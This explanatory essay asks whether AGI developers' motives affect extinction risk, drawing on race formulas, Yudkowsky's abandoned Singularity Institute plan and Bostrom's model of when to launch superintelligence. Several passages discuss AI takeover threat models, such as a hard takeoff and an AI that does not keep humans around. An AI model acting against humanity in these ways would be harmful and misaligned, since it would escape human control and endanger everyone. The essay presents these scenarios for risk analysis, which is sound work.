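# Do the motives of AGI developers change the risk of powerful AI arriving before it is safe?

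## How a developer's motives could change the risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing that governments should stop AGI developers, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all specifically aimed to build AGI. The heads of the first three companies have signed a statement that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. The reasons they give for building it anyway include curing disease and keeping the technology out of worse hands. Those reasons may affect how dangerous the work is, or they may make very little difference because other people with other aims would have built much the same systems at about the same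 time.

Developers do not agree on what would count as AGI. OpenAI publicly defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but according to leaked documents, its contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Aguirre's test is stricter, requiring a system to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to perform essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. A chess program is intelligent but not general, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is not autonomous. A system with all three properties could pursue a goal through many kinds of work without anyone checking each step, which is why people fear losing control of AGI more than of AI in general.

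Several of the loftier reasons for building it belong to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as disease, ageing and death. The definition that Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* takes from the movement's own FAQ adds that such technology should be widely available. It would be easy to assume that a transhumanist must want AGI quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, did observe that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies the movement hopes for, and took this as a reason, other things being equal, to move as fast as possible. But the same essay makes safety from extinction the movement's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", since nobody becomes posthuman if everybody is dead. So the label alone does not settle whether a developer will hurry or wait. (Bostrom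 came back to this trade-off with a calculation in 2026.)

Other groups want AGI for other reasons. According to Aguirre, academic researchers were mostly curious about intelligence and had only a vague list of benefits in mind, such as new medicines and materials. Companies want profit, and AGI in particular appeals to them because it could replace workers outright in a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. Governments cite science and growth, and worry that a rival will gain a military advantage. The people deliberately pursuing superintelligence hope for cures, an end to ageing, fusion power or the uploading of minds to computers, and Aguirre thinks they also want power. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also cites the principle that people end up building whatever they can, and the belief that a less scrupulous competitor will build AGI otherwise. Some researchers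 simply like the problem, the salary or the status.

### Two meanings of "arriving first"

AI research and safety research both take time, but extra money may not speed them up equally. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, argued in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that people able to make progress on safety would need to start training years before they were urgently needed. He thought a sudden hundred million dollars in grants would mostly get a thousand scientists to rewrite their proposals. The field now has many more people, but if the argument still holds even in part, delaying powerful AI by a year would help safety more than spending a year's budget in a rush.

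AI could also arrive before some other route to greater intelligence. One is whole brain emulation, which Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes as scanning an entire human brain, decoding its circuitry and running a one-to-one simulation on a computer. Another is making people more intelligent, by choosing or editing the genes of embryos or by intervening in adult brains. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for enhancing people first because humans already share basic values and other humans can usually follow their reasoning. Somewhat smarter researchers might therefore solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, where today's researchers would fail on the first attempt.

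Emulation is the more doubtful of the two. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists two possible advantages, that emulations would come with human values and that the change might be slower. It also objects that human nature may be a poor template and that it is not clear why the change would be slower. Half-finished emulation research could also give AI developers a brain-inspired design that nobody understands well. Even if emulation fully succeeded, there would still be a second transition to get through, from emulations to AI. The summary concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both is unclear.

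Genetic enhancement may take too long to help. Benson-Tilsen (2026) concedes in an *FAQ* that the children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, and that the method is almost useless if AGI comes within 15. The leaders of the big AI companies expect it much sooner. Benson-Tilsen still thinks the work is worthwhile and supports this with a calculation. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and that it causes catastrophe unless enhanced people have already found a way to prevent one. The chance that it arrives between year 40 and year 50 is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%, so finding the solution in year 40 instead of year 50 removes about five percentage points of risk. At 10% a year, the gain falls to about one point. An earlier essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), gives only the reasons to expect human intelligence amplification (HIA) to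 reduce the danger and leaves the contrary reasons for later. An obvious one is that some of the enhanced people would build AGI.

Motives matter in this second race because some of them could be satisfied without AGI. Somebody who wants AGI in order to cure disease could, in principle, accept the cures from another source, but somebody who wants to own the leading AI company could not accept a substitute. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a credible alternative would make AGI harder to justify, but guesses that the effect would be small, because many of the people advancing AI want money, power or status and would find some other justification.

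### Who gets there, when, and how carefully

A developer's motives can change the risk in three ways. They can change who reaches AGI first, for instance by bringing in a founder who would otherwise have done something else, along with staff and investors who share the founder's aim. They can also change when AGI arrives and how much care the developer takes, meaning how long it tests a system, how much it spends on safety research and whether it would stop if the results were bad.

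A simple formula puts these together. Give each developer a chance *p* of being first and a chance *c* of causing a catastrophe if it is. The total risk *R* is the sum over all developers:

*R* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

The first channel affects the *p*'s and the third affects the *c*'s. Timing also affects the *c*'s, because there is more time for safety research if powerful AI arrives later.

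Suppose, as an invented example, that at least one of the existing developers is certain to reach AGI, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. A new developer then enters out of concern about that risk. It has a 30% chance of being first, and because it is more careful than the others, its own risk of causing a catastrophe is 10%.

| Invented case | Newcomer's share of the risk | Rivals' share of the risk | Total |
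|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | none | 100% × 30% = 30% | 30% |
| Newcomer enters, rivals carry on as before | 30% × 10% = 3% | 70% × 30% = 21% | 24% |
| Newcomer enters, rivals hurry | 30% × 10% = 3% | 70% × 40% = 28% | 31% |

If the rivals do not react, the newcomer achieves its aim and the risk falls by six points. If its entry makes them hurry and their risk rises to 40%, the overall risk is slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed away, even though the newcomer is as careful as before. In general, entry helps only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than *p*(*r* − *c*)/(1 − *p*), where *r* is the rivals' risk before the newcomer arrives, *p* is the newcomer's chance of being first, and *c* is the newcomer's own risk. In the example, the limit is a rise of about 8.6 points, to 38.6%. For a newcomer with a 5% chance of being first, the limit is only about one point, so a small,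 careful project that alarms its larger rivals can easily do net harm.

The newcomer's effect on total risk also depends on which rival it displaces. The 30% might be the average for two rivals that are equally likely to be first, a careful one at 20% and a careless one at 40%. If the newcomer's whole chance of being first comes from the careless rival, total risk falls to 21%. If it comes from the careful one, perhaps because the newcomer hires that company's safety-minded staff, total risk is 27%. Both figures assume that no developer hurries.

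The newcomer's 10% is the least certain number. Nobody can measure it in advance, and founders who trust their own intentions have a reason to estimate it low. Aguirre observes that each company and country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power it seeks, and they cannot all be right. If the newcomer's risk is really 30%, as its rivals' was, and the rivals still hurry, the total risk is 37%.

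The formula simplifies in three ways. It assumes that the first developer to build AGI determines the outcome, so it understates the danger if a careful winner could not prevent a careless runner-up from causing a catastrophe later. It also assumes that somebody builds AGI. Over a fixed period, say the next twenty years, the *p*'s may add up to less than one. The remainder is the chance that nobody builds AGI in that time, which would give the slower alternatives an opening. A founder who speeds up the whole field reduces that chance, regardless of who finishes first. Finally, the formula leaves out how strongly rivals react to one another, which formal models of an AI race address.

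### Idealistic and competitive motives

From here on, an idealistic motive means a wish for some outcome for the world, such as fewer deaths or a safe transition, whoever brings it about. A competitive motive means a wish to be ahead of a rival, for profit, power or prestige, or from fear of what the rival would do. The difference is clearest when someone else pulls ahead and is doing the work well. A pure idealist would be relieved and might help, while a pure competitor would speed up. Prestige alone can be enough to make a developer speed up. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that AGI researchers take very seriously the prospect of someone else solving the problem first, and can picture the headlines. Catastrophe had been much less vivid to Yudkowsky, who admits that he acknowledged the safety problem for some time without emotionally believing that failure was possible.

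Idealistic and competitive motives are rarely separate in practice, because an idealist who distrusts the other developers has a reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states do. If sincere, this is a hope for the world, but it is also a reason for their companies to move quickly. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against particular regulations, including rules on copyrighted training material, and in those cases the public-spirited argument also serves its commercial interest. Aguirre thinks much of this talk is a way to avoid regulation. He cites Meta, which has argued both that America must cement its technological lead and that Meta should release its most powerful systems openly, which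 would make them available to America's rivals.

None of this proves that the stated motive is false, since a person can believe an argument and also profit from it. But founding an AGI company serves both the stated motive and the profit motive, so it is poor evidence for either. Competition also does not always encourage haste. A company that wants to be selling products in ten years has a selfish reason to avoid a disaster, at least one that would ruin the company but that its customers would survive.

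### Which evidence of motive to trust

Public statements are the weakest evidence of a developer's motives, because they are easy to make and developers have reason to impress investors, recruits and regulators. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, analyses the problem using signalling games. A signal is informative only if it reliably accompanies the behaviour it is supposed to indicate, so outsiders learn almost nothing from a declaration of good intentions that a careless company could copy. Statements that make AGI seem inevitable can also draw attention away from developers' choices and their responsibility for bringing it closer. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by the heads of AI companies and finds that they present AGI as the natural next step in human history. Altman's begins the story with people learning to "melt sand" into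 computer chips and continues along "the path to the Intelligence Age".

Statements that developers made before there was money at stake deserve more weight as evidence of their motives. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that while AI safety was unfashionable, one could at least assume that anyone discussing it was genuinely interested, but that this would no longer hold once large grants were available. The same applies to people who talked about building AGI when doing so could ruin their reputation. Early statements can't show whether those motives changed after investors arrived. They are also better evidence of sincerity than of judgement, since a sincere person can be reckless.

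Private documents, such as emails between founders, rank higher as evidence than public statements because the writers were not addressing the public. The two can differ widely. Aguirre reports that companies and investors who avoid talking publicly about replacing workers have "no such compunction" in private. But a private email may be meant to recruit a colleague or win over a donor, and outsiders often see only the messages that one side in a quarrel chose to release.

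Costly acts are the best evidence available. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in politics, reputation or money, if it fails to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds:

- Tying hands: a public commitment made before an audience, for example a promise to test models before release.
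- Sunk costs: spending priced in from the start, such as building large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price that falls due later, for instance from continuing checks on how a data centre uses its chips.
- Reducible costs: money spent up front that the sender may recover over time, as with research into models whose workings people can interpret.

On this account, a public promise can rise above the bottom of the ranking if breaking it would hurt the company. But Rosenstock points out that a sacrifice large enough to be convincing may be too large for a company that has to compete. The absence of large sacrifices is therefore weak evidence of bad motives, since it may only reflect competitive pressure.

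A developer's motives can be unclear even when it makes a real sacrifice. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release broadly because of its skill at cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the company instead gave access to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare before less responsible developers had anything equivalent. Withholding its most capable model from general sale presumably cost Anthropic revenue, which supports the stated reason. But customers and investors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell, which could have appealed to a company interested only in its market position. Slowing down while a rival took the lead would be harder to explain as a competitive move.

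## The Singularity Institute: a plan to build AI that its author stopped

When Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up his plan to build superintelligence, he had a donor but no investors, customers or product. Commercial motives therefore explain little of what he did, and his case comes fairly close to showing the effect of an idealistic motive alone. From 1996 he wanted to build the AI as fast as possible, but from late 2002 he refused to start writing it until he had a theory of how to make it safe, even though his hopes for what it would achieve had hardly changed.

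### A race against nanotechnology

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that at eleven he expected to work on nanotechnology. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds its makers, and immediately decided to spend his life creating one. By November, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) was offering readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

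Yudkowsky's stated motives were transhumanist and highly idealistic. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) cited the same daily death toll that Bostrom would use in 2003, and said he was working to end death, old age, poverty and torture permanently. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see it. He also wrote that the movement had no place for anyone who would consider a Singularity brought about by someone else a failure.

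Still, his main reason for hurrying was the fear that humanity would destroy itself before the Singularity, not the wish to end death. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post that quotes his early writing at length, includes a 1999 message in which he said that, as an altruist, he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. But he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival and expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015.

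In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated when each technology would arrive at the then-current rate of progress, assuming that none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices joining a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
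| Uploading a mind to a computer | 2040 |

On these figures AI would come ten years too late. But he thought money and effort could speed up AI more easily than the other routes to greater intelligence, so he set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. The first plan was to release an open-source AI design, get software companies to use it as a programming tool, and let the resulting industry do much of the work. After the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000, he replaced this with a small private team. In January 2001, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave the institute's long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly.

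He argued against waiting because somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. He thought a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. This argument has the same form as the one that a company must build AGI before a less scrupulous competitor does, except that the competitor is another technology. It also depends on his forecast of a war before 2015, which was wrong. If he had met his target, he would have gambled on an untested superintelligence to escape a danger that was not close.

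### Why he thought the AI would be good

In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could not be picky about what kind of Singularity it got. He could accept this because he believed a superintelligence would be moral without anyone making it so. He inferred that much more intelligence would bring much more morality, because his own ethics had come from thinking and a chimpanzee cannot follow even a simple puzzle about cooperation.

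By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *q* be the chance that anything matters at all. If nothing matters, every outcome is worth zero, and that case cannot favour building a superintelligence or leaving it unbuilt. The expected advantage of building one is then

*q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q* × *D*

where *D* is the advantage if something does matter. Humans had failed for 2,500 years to discover what matters. A superintelligence could find out and would act accordingly, so *D* must be positive. Anyone who objected that it might kill everybody was saying either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and in the second case there was no reason to object.

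The mistake is in the words "would act accordingly". Yudkowsky had assumed that whatever people mean by "right" must also be an argument that compels any mind. But human survival can matter a great deal to humans even if no argument compels a machine to care about it. *D* could then be enormously negative, even after excluding the case where nothing matters. He blames the mistake partly on haste. With so many lives at stake, he had thought it excusable to go ahead on his best guess without defining "intelligence" or "morality" precisely, and this vagueness kept him from seeing the mistake.

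His first doubt, in 2000, was about fairness to other people. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning, and so would have a reason to oppose his project and support another. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret it. He began designing a fallback morality for the AI to use if it did not discover one by itself. He expected this to be a small fix, but trying to specify a morality in terms a programmer could use showed him how little he had understood. He now says that doing the detailed work was what mattered, not his reasons for looking into the problem.

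Yudkowsky gave up his old belief slowly. When he revised his principles in April 2001, he still thought that a superintelligence would probably be "super-ethical", and doubted only that its ethics would resemble kindness. He even suggested that humanity could share the goal of creating a superintelligence that was certain to exterminate humans, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age. So for a time he worked on safety without treating it as a reason to slow down.

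### The decision not to write code

In late 2002, Yudkowsky reviewed his 1997 designs with a better understanding of how a powerful optimiser behaves. He concluded that they would have been fatal, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains how he then changed his standard for proceeding. He had previously asked whether going ahead at full speed was the best option available. He now decided that even the best project in the world could kill everyone, and that he would not proceed until he knew it was safe.

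Samantha Atkins, commenting on the post, asked whether any human could be 100% certain of that. Yudkowsky replied that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted an exact statement of what would make the AI friendly, a proof that it had this property at the start (assuming the computer chips worked), and a theory of what would happen when it modified itself. By 2008 he had none of these and had written no code for the AI. The institute's stated purpose also changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

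At AGI conferences, he writes, people respected those who had code or were ready to write it once they had funding, and saying "I'm not ready" meant losing status. His decision to stop is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a declaration would be, though he gave up no revenue and kept an institute that could raise money for safety work. The account is also his own, written six years later, but the texts from 1996 to 2001 confirm the part least flattering to him.

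### Legg's objection: the cautious group will not be first

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, replied under the 2008 post that the strategy was risky. He argued that people working on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that the institute was one small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. If another group built AGI first, the institute's work was unlikely to affect the future. Legg wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", even if that only reduced the chance of it killing everyone from almost certain to probable.

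Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that building AGI before a reckless rival helps only if the winner's own plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that safety determines which designs are acceptable, so it can't be attached to a finished AGI as a module.

The two positions fit into one formula. Let *f* be a group's chance of being first, *s* the chance that its AI would be safe, and *r* the chance that a rival's would be. If the rivals carry on as before, the group raises the overall chance of a safe outcome by

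*f* × (*s* − *r*)

Legg worried that caution would make *f* tiny, while Nesov worried that haste would leave *s* no higher than *r*, in which case *f* would make no difference. The table uses invented numbers, with *r* at 2%.

| Invented case | Hasty group, 20% chance of being first | Patient group, 2% chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| Partial safety work helps | *s* = 10%, gain of 1.6 points | *s* = 60%, gain of 1.2 points |
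| Partial safety work achieves nothing | *s* = 2%, no gain | *s* = 60%, gain of 1.2 points |

The disagreement is largely about whether half-finished safety work has any value. Nesov compared it to a 150-bit password, where someone who knows 100 bits gains nothing by finding ten more. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought this comparison was wrong because there could be many outcomes between good and bad. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence either way. Nesov allowed one exception to the strict rule. If doom was otherwise 99.9% likely, he thought a plan known to have a 1% chance of working should go ahead.

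Legg was right that others would get ahead. The institute never built its AI, and the organisations now leading the field did not wait for the kind of theory Yudkowsky wanted. But a group can follow Legg's advice to make the first AGI safer without being first itself. Suppose a safety group persuades a developer with a 30% chance of being first to adopt its partial methods. With the numbers in the table's first row, the gain is 30% × 8, or 2.4 points, which is more than the hasty group achieves by racing. Nesov accepted this route too, provided the developer held back its AGI until the safety work was finished. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who was trying to build one, made a similar point in the thread. He said that if a practical project had a breakthrough, it would be very good to have people around who had already thought deeply about the theory.

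A commenter called Yvain proposed a compromise in which the group would continue safety research until the last moment it could still win. More exactly, the formula favors waiting as long as another year raises the safety advantage, *s* − *r*, by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of being first, *f*. If the safety advantage would grow from 10 points to 12 while the chance of being first fell from 10% to 9%, waiting is slightly better. Yudkowsky refused this compromise, partly because he doubted that anyone careless about safety was able enough to win soon. William Quixote later objected that able people can have different values, and may accept risks to others that Yudkowsky would not. Even a decent person may work for an institution that pushes them to act against their values.

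The problem with Yvain's rule is that the developer has to supply the numbers. In the same thread, Carl Shulman warned that a developer might argue for fewer precautions because a rival is even more reckless. He did not think the argument was wrong in itself, but it goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. A group is likely to overestimate the safety of its own AI and underestimate that of its rivals', because both errors flatter it. Suppose the hasty group believes that its own AI has a 10% chance of being safe and its rivals' 2%, when the true figures are 5% and 10%. It thinks that racing adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome, when racing actually subtracts one point.

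### Goertzel's objection to the "Scary Idea"

Yudkowsky's rule makes sense only if building AGI without a proof of safety would probably end in disaster. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, called this the institute's Scary Idea and complained that nobody there had set out a clear argument for it. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and had to put the argument together himself:

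- An advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably have a "hard takeoff", a jump to far beyond human ability too fast for people to respond.
- Its design would come from the great majority of possible minds, which do not fit well enough with complex and fragile human values.
- Such a mind would probably not keep humans around.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises but did not accept the premises. The complaint about the missing argument was fair, because an institute that asks a whole field to wait for a proof should explain why in one place. The second premise is also doubtful as stated, because developers do not choose a mind at random. But a good deal of risk remains even if disaster is not nearly certain. If a hard takeoff has a 50% chance, and a mind that went through one has a 50% chance of being hostile or indifferent to people, the risk from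 that route alone is 25%. That is far too high for a developer to ignore, even though it would not prove that every project without a proof of safety is suicidal.

In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AI that destroyed humanity would lose the benefits of cooperating with it indefinitely. This is close to what Yudkowsky had believed in 1997. Other readers appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. Nesov replied that the principle shows only why trading with the weaker party is better than ignoring it, and does not cover an AI that could take the other party apart and build something more productive from the material.

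### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky's 1996 announcement also advertised a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence, but he soon stopped regarding enhancement as the main route. *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) gave three reasons: the world might not last long enough, he trusted humans even less than AIs, and the first enhanced people would build AI anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. His 2000 plan kept enhancement as an emergency measure. If nanotechnology came before AI, somebody might use it to enhance a human brain, in the hope that the enhanced person could write the AI.

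Yudkowsky returned to the idea of enhancement at about the time he stopped his own project. In a message of December 9, 2002, which a reader quoted under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he would like research organisations to pursue it. He would give them all his ideas if somebody provided at least $100 million a year and resolved the legal problems with the FDA. He thought nobody was giving enhancement enough attention for that to happen, and computers kept getting faster, so the institute stayed with AI.

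The case for enhancement looks much better once AI itself is the main danger. Yudkowsky no longer needed to beat nanotechnology by 2010, and he no longer trusted an AI more than a person. His third reason for not bothering with enhancement in 1998 was that AI would follow anyway. That is now a risk of the method, which works only if the enhanced people learn how to align an AI before any of them builds one.

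Enhancing people also takes time. Yudkowsky told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could not see any reasonable law delaying AI for very long on a planet full of computers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and the book's website recommends enhancing people first. In 2000 he had opposed banning even nanotechnology, because rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. The same objection applies to a ban on AI. It is weaker if he is right that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, since a rogue state would then gain nothing by building one, but the state would have to believe this to be deterred.

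### The same motive, before and after

Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI*, recalls having been an accelerationist for several years, and says that he and his co-author on the 2025 book still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". He wanted to end death and feared extinction in 2000, and he still does. But he stopped believing that an AI would be good by default and that a worse technology was about to arrive. Someone who knew only his motives could not have predicted whether he would hurry to build AI or stop.

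His motives may still have made stopping easier. He had said from the start that he would count somebody else's success as his own, so he could stop building the AI without giving up what he wanted from it. A founder who needed to build it himself would have lost more by stopping.

Stopping probably did little to reduce the risk directly. Suppose, generously, that his project had a one in a thousand chance of being first and would then have been certain to cause a catastrophe, while a rival that came first would have had a 30% chance of causing one. His withdrawal then lowered the total risk by 0.07 percentage points. It also left the work to people who had not accepted his argument. He writes that when he told other AGI researchers how unlikely their designs were to be safe, they asked how he could be so sure that they would not win the lottery.

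## Does wanting to end death justify haste? Bostrom's 2026 calculation

Yudkowsky decided to wait for a safe design, even though people he hoped to save would die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a wait is justified, given such deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may reasonably accept a high risk, or may postpone the operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon.

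The calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only a choice's effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view would count the total value of the future, including the lives of people not yet born. The person-affecting view fits a developer who mainly wants to stop people dying, so the result shows how much haste that motive would support if nothing else mattered.

### Launch now or never

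In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, Bostrom gives people now alive an average of 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A constant death rate of *m* gives an average of 1/*m* more years, which here is about 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when

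(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version uses a yearly death rate of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and multiplies each year by its quality, *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. Never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit on acceptable risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years matters much more. If superintelligence did not slow ageing and gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%, or 67% if those years were twice as good.

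These limits are break-even points. Launching at a risk of 97% gives almost the same life expectancy as never launching, even though launching would almost certainly mean death now and never launching would mean an ordinary life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this model.

### How long to wait

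A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by the same proportion every year. If the risk starts at *p*₀, then after *t* years it is *P* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where a cut of 10% a year corresponds to *r* = 0.105. The expected number of remaining years is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is their chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years they then gain. Differentiating shows that *E* is still rising, and waiting is therefore worthwhile, as long as

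yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

During a year's wait, a share *m*₀ of people die, of whom a share 1 − *P* would have survived the launch. The small deduction *m*₁ accounts for the year of ordinary life that people get before taking the risk. At a risk *P* of 20%, with *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or 0.0193. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

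This agrees with the solution in the paper's Appendix A:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Both versions say to launch once *P* has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). For a cut of 10% a year that is 18.6%, and a risk of 20% gets there in about eight months. If safety never improves, *r* is zero and the threshold is the 97% of the simpler model. (A LessWrong reader who reprogrammed the model found one error in the paper's table. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the best delay is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

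Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If launching now carries a 50% risk of killing everyone and that risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because the safety work is soon done. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. At 1% a year, waiting helps so little that it is best to launch at once, despite the 50% risk.

The constant death rate distorts the result more than it appears to. A rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years, but it has many of them dying much sooner than they really will. The 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Under the rule, a death rate of 0.75% makes waiting at a risk of 20% worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about half a percentage point a year. The death rate would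 climb as the same people grew older, but for the next decade or so the model makes waiting look roughly three times as harmful as it is.

The rule also gives different answers for different people. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes for everybody after a launch, and so loses nothing by waiting a year. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should wait only if waiting lowers the risk from AI by more than 7.9 percentage points. Bostrom therefore expects people who are old or sick, or whose lives are poor or miserable, to have reason to want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. An old person may prefer delay for a grandchild's sake, and the grandchild may prefer haste for the grandparent's, but Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

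### Impatience and the quality of the prize

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. A 3% discount rate reduces the value of a year by 3% for every year it lies ahead. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the ordinary 40 are worth 18, and the break-even risk for the choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%. Bostrom then allows for diminishing returns, since ten extra years mean more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390. A typical estimate of this effect from health economics lowers the break-even risk to about 61%.

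The best delays, from the paper's tables, move in the same directions:

| Starting risk and yearly cut | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and later life twice as good | The same, with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, cut by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50%, cut by 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50%, cut by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
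| 80%, cut by 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 80%, cut by 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

The best policy hardly depends on the other assumptions when safety improves quickly. But if safety improves by 1% a year, a modest discount rate can change the best policy from launching today to waiting a generation, and doubling the quality of later life can change it back. Nobody knows which row describes the real world, so there is little reason to trust the exact dates. Bostrom asked LessWrong readers not to fixate on the numbers.

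The hope of a better life after launch justifies only a limited amount of haste. Even if that life were infinitely good, the developer would still want to maximise the chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk falling by 10% a year, the developer should never launch while the risk is above 34%. A founder's hopes, however grand, therefore don't justify ignoring a high risk that is falling.

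### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety, which has so far improved at a steady rate, to improve faster between AGI's arrival and its wide deployment, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, before falling to 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. Those first four months reduce the risk by 30%, which would take seven years at the earlier rate.

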